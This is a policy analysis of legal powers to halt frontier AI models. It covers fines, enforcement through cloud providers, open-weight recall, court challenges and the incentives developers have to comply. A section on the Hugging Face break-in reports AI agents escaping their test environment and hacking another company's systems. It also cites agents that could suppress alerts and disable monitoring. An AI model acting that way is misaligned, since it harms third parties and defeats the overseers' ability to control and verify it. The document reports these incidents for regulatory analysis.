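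Requiring a judge's approval could even improve compliance. A developer that thinks an official has exceeded their legal authority may be tempted to keep operating and contest the order later. It generally cannot do that with an injunction, and contempt fines have no fixed daily limit like the one in Lieu's bill. One compromise would be to let an official halt a model immediately, so that the government could respond to an emergency, but have the order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

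### What the fines would cost

A $20 million daily fine would take about 15% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The burden varies greatly with the company's size. OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, and that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was about $400 billion.

| Maximum penalty, unless noted | Revenue of $13bn (OpenAI, 2025) | Revenue of $50bn | Revenue of $400bn (Alphabet, 2025) |
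|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, ignoring an order: $20m a day | 56% of daily revenue | 15% | 1.8% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, other violations: $2m a day | 5.6% of daily revenue | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Hawley's bill: at least $1m a day | 2.8% of daily revenue | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual turnover | $390m | $1.5bn | $12bn |
| SB 53: $1m per violation | 40 minutes' revenue | 11 minutes' | 1 minute's |
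| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3m | 2 hours' revenue | 32 minutes' | 4 minutes' |

The state penalties are trivial for companies of this size. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of a year's revenue, equals only eleven days of revenue, and less for a fast-growing company because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover. If a developer's revenue grew from $13 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would equal less than three days of its current revenue. At $20 million a day, a company with revenue of $50 billion would have to ignore an American order for 75 days to owe as much as the EU's ordinary maximum of $1.5 billion.

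Comparing a fine with total revenue makes the fine look weaker than it is when the order covers only one model. If the model brought in half of the $50 billion and the company kept 30% of that after running costs, it would earn about $20.5 million a day from the model, roughly equal to the maximum fine. For a less important model, the fine would be much larger than the earnings. For a flagship, the company would also have to consider the customers it might lose to competitors, which mattered more than daily profit in the Pennsylvania example.

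A flat daily fine therefore works poorly in an industry where one company can earn thirty times as much as another. Alphabet would have to be fined about $160 million a day to face the same 15% burden as the $50 billion developer. Congress could instead set the fine as a share of daily revenue, or rely on contempt of court, which lets a judge keep raising the fine until the company obeys.

### The powers compared

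| Power and status | Who can order a halt | Finding required | Speed and court review | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline; stays in force unless a court suspends it | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force | Nobody | None | None | No halt to disobey; up to $1m for other violations |
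| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | None | None | No halt to disobey; up to $3m for other violations |
| China's public release rules, in force | Regulators | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Approval needed before release; a lawsuit does not normally suspend an order | Penalties under data and cybersecurity laws; blocking of foreign services |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred | Applies during appeal; petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20m a day |
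| Senate draft, no text published by mid-September | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Challenge in federal court | Not announced |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, circulating since October | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | Judge decides first | Contempt of court |
| Anthropic's proposal to California, October | Court, at the attorney general's request | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Judge decides first | Contempt of court |
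| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, before the House | Congress, through the ban itself; then a new federal department | Work on superintelligence, or on advanced AI without a permit | Ban applies without an individual order | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| California's November report, awaiting legislation | State officials | Emergency in which the developer refuses to act | Immediate; appeals not yet settled | Not yet settled |

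## What an order can reach

Most of these powers depend on a developer being able to switch its model off and on officials knowing whether it has. Both conditions largely hold for a hosted model. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A company that uses a model internally can stop, but outsiders have little chance of telling whether it did.

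### Switching off a hosted model

To withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, Anthropic had to end access through other companies as well as through its own website, coding tool and API. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resold the model through their cloud services. GitHub had added it to Copilot, an assistant for programmers, on the day of its release and suspended it across all Copilot products three days later (GitHub, 2026). According to an Amazon notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

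The programmer Simon Willison (2026) timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. He got his last answer just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the government's letter arrived, and an error message a minute later. His record covers only one account, but it suggests that Anthropic cut off access quickly once it acted. The company probably spent most of the evening working out what the letter required and coordinating with its resellers.

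Copies on large customers' own servers could take longer to shut down. A developer may install a model at a bank or government agency that wants to keep its data on its own systems. If those systems have no internet connection, the developer cannot switch the model off remotely and must rely on the customer to do it.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but anyone whose software requested Fable 5 by name had to change it. Willison, for example, got an error message telling him to use Opus 4.8 instead. GitHub had promoted Fable 5 for long, autonomous programming tasks, which a sudden shutdown could interrupt. Amit Relan, who runs the software company mFilterIt, argued in Quick Heal's *90 minutes to shutdown* that businesses should rethink their dependence on AI that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Businesses could reduce that dependence by using models with open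 weights, which would make it harder for the next order to cut them off.

Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a developer has shut down a hosted model. Willison needed only an ordinary account, and a regulator could run the same test from many accounts in several countries. The test could still miss a developer that kept serving a few chosen customers or offered the same model under another name.

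### If the developer refused

Amazon cut off its customers at Anthropic's request. If a developer refused an order, an authority with the right legal powers could go directly to the companies the developer depends on, much as cities made Airbnb responsible for its hosts' listings. These companies differ widely in what they could stop.

| Outside company | What it could cut off | What would keep running |
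|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its resale of the model, and any computers the developer rents from it | Computers the developer owns or rents elsewhere |
| Chip supplier | New chips and technical support | Chips already installed |
| App store | New downloads of the developer's app | The website, the API and most installed apps |
| Payment firm | Card payments from subscribers | Free use, and business customers who pay by bank transfer |

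Only the cloud provider could stop a model within hours. Chip suppliers have more influence over a developer's plans for the next few years, since the developer needs new chips to train later models. App stores and payment firms could hurt a consumer business, but would hardly affect a developer that sells mainly to other companies through an API.

Cloud providers might hesitate to act against a developer that brings them revenue, but Amazon warned officials about Fable 5 despite its stake in Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks. Such a provider can give an authority technical information as well as cut off a customer.

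Google would be the hardest developer to reach this way. It owns data centres, designs its own AI chips and runs one of the two main app stores for phones. If Google refused to withdraw a model, the authority would have to ask Google to enforce the order against itself. Cutting the electricity to a data centre would work, but it would also shut down every other service in the building.

### Why open weights cannot be recalled

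The developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. During those twelve days, an order to withhold the weights could still have kept the model under Moonshot's control. The Chinese government was best placed to issue one, because Moonshot is based in China.

Once the weights were public, Moonshot could only close its own service and take down the file, even if it cooperated fully. Websites that distribute models could also delete their copies. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded, which they can share or retrain to remove the safeguards. Officials would struggle even to count the copies, because download figures don't show how many people later shared the file or are running it. The EU's power to request that a developer "recall" a model can therefore achieve little after the weights are published.

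An order could still reduce the use of open models. The largest ones need a lot of expensive hardware, so many people use copies that cloud companies run, and an authority could tell those companies to stop. That would inconvenience ordinary users far more than it would a criminal group or foreign government with its own computers.

An order against a closed model also does not affect open models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7 could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so halting Fable did not make that ability unavailable.

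Officials therefore have to test an open model, and decide whether to block it, before its developer publishes the weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, they had until 4 November.

### Use inside the company

A company that withdraws a model from public use may keep using it to write code or help develop the next model. It could even use the computers that had been serving customers for its own research.

The June order covered only part of this internal use, because Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it was disabling the models for "all our customers", which leaves open whether its American staff kept using them.

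Anthropic's engineers almost certainly had to run Fable 5 to test its new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls because of those safeguards. An order that banned all internal use could have kept them from fixing the model. Regulators could instead allow named staff to run the model for safety work, but they would then need to know what else those staff were doing with it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

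An AI model can also cause harm outside the company that built it without being publicly released. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Willison (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own.

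OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they began accessing the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for help with the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier warning signs could have prompted a faster response.

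One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 had become generally available on 9 July. But OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI on 10 July to withdraw all its products from the public, the break-in could still have happened the next day, even if the company had fully complied.

In July OpenAI called the prototype a "pre-release model", but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" it. The difference could matter a great deal under a law that applies only to released models.

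Attorneys general from 15 states, including Pennsylvania, told OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe. They wrote that the tests "pose an imminent risk of serious harm", according to City & State PA (2026). Their letter was unusual because it sought to halt an activity inside the company. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for future tests, which suggests that it meant to continue testing in some form. The states had no obvious way to find out whether OpenAI carried on as before.

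California found it hard to investigate OpenAI from outside the company. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

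OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that Bonta was singling it out for something every major AI company had found. Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, but Bonta also wanted to know about the other incidents.

Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it could count violations in other ways. He also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI would risk contempt if it disobeyed a court order, but someone would still have to discover the disobedience.

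### Checking that a model is off

The simplest check is to make a developer demonstrate that it can shut a model down. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call in July that no law guarantees this. In California's November report, an expert panel recommended requiring such demonstrations. Developers could probably start soon with hosted models, since Anthropic has already had to shut one down for real. But a successful demonstration proves only that the company can shut a model down. The company could turn the model back on after the inspectors left.

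Computing records are better for checking that training has stopped than for checking that employees have stopped using a finished model. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, which would show up in the usage records that cloud providers already keep for billing. A developer that owns its data centres would have to supply its own records. Running a finished model for a small group of employees takes far fewer chips and is easy to mistake for other work.

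In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get stronger evidence. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that those records could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret supply. Shavit left several technical problems unsolved, so a regulator could not use this research design in an emergency.

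California's panel more modestly proposed that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The state would depend on the companies' own figures, which may be incomplete even if the company is honest. Boone reports that Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

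Inspectors could check for themselves if they could see which programs were running on the company's computers and had enough technical knowledge to recognise a banned model under a new name. Two research organisations with the right skills, METR and Redwood Research, did similar work when they assessed how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but they worked with OpenAI. An inspector enforcing a halt order would need access even if the company did not consent.

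It is also difficult to keep auditors independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. The panel recommended that California license auditors and consider having the state assign them to companies. The state has sped up laws to create a register of auditors and set standards for them, but it would need further legislation to impose inspections that companies cannot refuse.

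Whistleblowers are currently the most practical way to detect secret internal use. Engineers can see which models their colleagues are running, and reporting it requires no new technology. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and the panel would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. The 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect staff from retaliation if they report harm. But a regulator cannot count on someone coming forward. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the 2023 dragging, yet California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not learn of it from any of them.

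## The argument that AI developers would comply, premise by premise

The case for expecting a frontier developer to obey a halt order rests on four premises:

1. The order would survive a challenge in court.
2. The firm cannot afford to lose what the authority controls.
3. The firm can afford to wait until the authority lifts the order.
4. The firm cannot get the rule changed before it has to obey.

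A developer has little reason to resist the order if all four premises hold, but it has a reason to resist if any one of them fails. It can ask for a stay if it expects to win in court, or defy the order if it has little to lose. A developer that cannot survive the halt will try to delay complying, and one with powerful allies may try to outlast the regulator.

### Would the order stand in court?

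Most challenges to a federal halt order would start from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside an agency's decision if it exceeds the agency's powers or lacks a reasoned basis. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have had to decide what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency. That should hurt an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI, as the Commerce Department arguably did in June. But Congress exempted decisions under the main export control statute from review under the Act, so Anthropic would probably have had to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it explained its decision badly.

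A developer could also argue that a model's answers are protected speech, but courts have not settled the point. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if it is protected, the government can restrict speech for a strong enough reason. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. A developer has a much better claim if officials are punishing it for its opinions, as Anthropic alleged the Pentagon had done.

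### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

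Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The dates and outcomes below come from the district court's order, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

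| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused a stay on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, two to one, 25 September |
| Main reasons | Retaliation for public criticism; no prior hearing; weak evidence | Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations |
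| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support had already been taken. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish a company for criticising it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

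The D.C. judges were far more deferential. In refusing a stay, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war. A court that weighed a halt order on a dangerous model the same way would leave the order in force throughout the lawsuit. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, arguing that the statute did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government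 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A careful authority could avoid most of what went wrong in California by writing down its evidence before acting, hearing the company if there was time, and not insulting it on social media. Lin also found that the Pentagon had shown no urgency that would justify skipping a hearing, so an authority that did show such urgency might be able to act without one.

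The dispute is only indirect evidence about halt orders, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of its model, and no law required the company to agree. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When the government retaliated, the company went to court instead of defying the government. It won an injunction in 17 days, about as long as the June halt lasted. Anthropic therefore knew in June that it could beat this administration in court, at least before one judge, but it still switched Fable 5 off and negotiated.

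The litigation also confirmed that developers cannot access some copies of their models. In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them to the Pentagon. By August nobody in the California case disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system.

### Challenges to a state's order

A developer could fight a state's halt order on all these grounds and also argue that federal law overrides it. That argument is fairly weak at present, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override a state law by itself.

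A developer might argue instead that a state may not disrupt a national market. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. A California order that covered only users in California would be easier to defend in court than one that required the developer to shut a model down everywhere. But a developer could comply with the narrower order by blocking users in California, some of whom might get around the block, as some Italians tried to do in 2023.

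### What the authority can take away

Lin's ruling includes a rare estimate of what a hostile government can cost a frontier developer. Anthropic said the Pentagon's measures, if a court let them stand, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had already moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic had a strong incentive to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against its estimate.

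Export controls can do a company much more harm than lost contracts, since they can cut it off from all its foreign customers, and violating them can send executives to prison. Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press, so it no longer has a planned listing at risk, but it still has a share price to protect. A listed company also owes investors accurate information, so managers who secretly disobeyed a major order would risk a securities fraud case as well.

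The best reason to doubt that officials would use all this power is that governments also depend on these companies. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened Anthropic. He raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security three days before his department called it a danger. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it with Claude for up to six months, while it forbade other contractors to use the model. By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

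This dependence protects a developer less than it might seem to. An authority can halt public access and exempt the government's own use, much as Commerce let federal agencies return to Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. Officials can also switch to a competitor. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and the Pentagon was willing to drop the company in the middle of a war. Both options work less well if an order covers every leading developer and every use. The military would then have no other supplier, and the generals might well lobby for the industry.

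Anthropic's refusal is also a reason not to assume that a large enough loss will make any company give in. The company risked billions of dollars rather than drop two restrictions, and told the court that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values". Those values favoured caution in this case, but a founder who sincerely believed that a halt would let a more reckless rival win could defy an order with the same conviction.

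### Could the firm afford to wait?

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, half of it from a model that an authority halts. An 18-day halt, like the one in June, would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, or 2.5% of a year's revenue. The loss would be smaller if customers moved to the company's older models in the meantime, as many of Anthropic's could. A year-long halt would cost $25 billion, and by then competitors would probably have released better models, so permission to sell the halted model again would be worth little.

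During the halt, the developer would still have to pay its largest costs, which are for rented data centres and for training its next model. A company with plenty of cash or another profitable business could cover these costs for a long time. Google could pay them from its advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models.

Developers are therefore much more likely to resist an open-ended order than a short one, even if the danger is the same. An authority can make the wait easier to bear by stating what the company must fix and when officials will review the order. Anthropic could expect the June halt to end fairly quickly, unlike a developer whose model has a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

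Compliance also depends on whether competitors have to stop. If only one firm has to stop, it loses customers to the others. An order to every firm removes that fear but increases the reward for defying it. Suppose three developers each have a third of the market. If an authority halts only one, that firm can keep its third by defying the order. If the authority halts all three and one carries on, that firm could win the whole market. But it would have to serve customers openly, so the authority would know at once whom to punish. Secret research is a bigger worry under an industry-wide halt, because a firm could use the time to get ahead without selling anything.

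A regulator would have less control over foreign competitors. The bill senators were drafting in September would cover the most advanced models, and Stan reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the American companies that have them. An order to those three would not bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. The government could block Moonshot's hosted service in the United States, but it could not remove open weights that Americans had already downloaded, and customers in other countries could switch to Moonshot freely. A developer losing business abroad would have a persuasive argument for lifting the order, but it would still have little reason to defy the order at home, where most of its staff and assets are.

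### Could the firm change the rule first?

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by the crypto and AI industries at $250 million. Crypto companies accounted for about $170 million of that, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

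That money funded groups on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, supports regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic in February.

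The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of campaign finance records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it for or against a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June. His defeat could have had many causes, but any state legislator considering a similar bill will have noticed how much was spent.

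The general election went badly for the industry. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by 26 October, while holding $34 million in cash. The AI super PACs lost their biggest bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. After the election, Representative Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, accused Republicans of letting the industry "run wild", according to Wilkins.

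AI developers therefore can't count on the public support that helped Uber. Many people use chatbots every day, but voters who dislike the industry may not defend one company's newest model, particularly if they can switch to another. The new Congress will find it hard to pass strict rules, since Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers.

A developer facing a federal order might do better to lobby the president, as TikTok did successfully. The app went offline in the United States in January 2025, hours before a ban that the Supreme Court had upheld took effect. It returned the next day because Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the ban. He then postponed enforcement several times, which let TikTok operate for months while the ban was still law.

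If the order comes from a state, developers can also ask Congress for preemption. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Senate draft from September would combine preemption with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. If those terms survive, companies that escaped a halt order from California could still face one from Washington. By contrast, the Texas law that overrode Austin's fingerprint rule imposed only lighter requirements, and Uber and Lyft had supported it.

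A developer that wants to change the rule before obeying it would have little time to do so. Uber and Lyft could keep operating for the 75 days before the vote on Proposition 22 because a court had granted them a stay. Without a stay, a developer has to switch off a hosted model within hours or days, and neither Congress nor a state legislature moves that fast. Lobbying is more likely to shorten a halt or prevent the next one than to excuse a company from obeying at the start.

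### How developers treat weaker obligations

Halt orders against AI developers are rare, but there is a longer record of how developers treat promises and lighter rules. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

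Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where publishing the details could help thieves. Even so, the scores suggest that companies often neglect a promise if nobody checks it. The scores also vary widely, so the best developer's record is a poor guide to how all developers would behave.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the plan required those safeguards only if a model could also act independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous. A similar dispute could arise over a halt order that let the developer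 define which models the order covered.

The newest promises are looser still. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the country's largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards, described in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Since the standards are voluntary, they give no official the power to halt a model's deployment. Companies that signed them might be embarrassed to break them, but because the president encouraged them to press ahead, a later halt order could look like a change of policy, which would give them an argument against it.

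This record is a poor guide to how developers would respond to a binding order. The consequences of breaking a voluntary commitment or violating SB 53 are small. Anthropic declined a request in June and obeyed an order the same evening. The record is more useful for predicting what happens after a model goes offline, when an authority may depend on the company's own account of its internal use, testing and repairs. Developers have been most inclined to neglect such reporting duties or interpret them in their own favour.

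### Where each premise is weakest

Courts are most likely to block an order if officials improvise its legal basis, write down their evidence afterwards and have publicly attacked the company. The Pentagon did all three in February and early March. It lost in California but won in Washington. A state order that reaches beyond the state's borders would also be vulnerable.

The regulator has the least leverage over a foreign developer with no local staff or assets, as European regulators found with Clearview. At home, its leverage is weakest over an owner who cares little about money or investors, or over the whole industry at once if the armed forces cannot do without AI developers.

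Waiting out a halt order is hardest for a company that sells little besides its models and has to withdraw its best one, with no end date and no known way to fix the problem, while its competitors keep selling. A developer in that position could comply on the first day and, within a month, start looking for ways to stall.

A firm has the best chance of changing the rule if a higher authority already sympathises with the firm. For example, California could order a model off the market while Congress was writing a preemption bill, or a federal agency could issue an order that the president did not want to enforce. In the second case, the developer might not need to win a vote or a lawsuit, since a promise from the incoming president was enough to bring TikTok back within a day.
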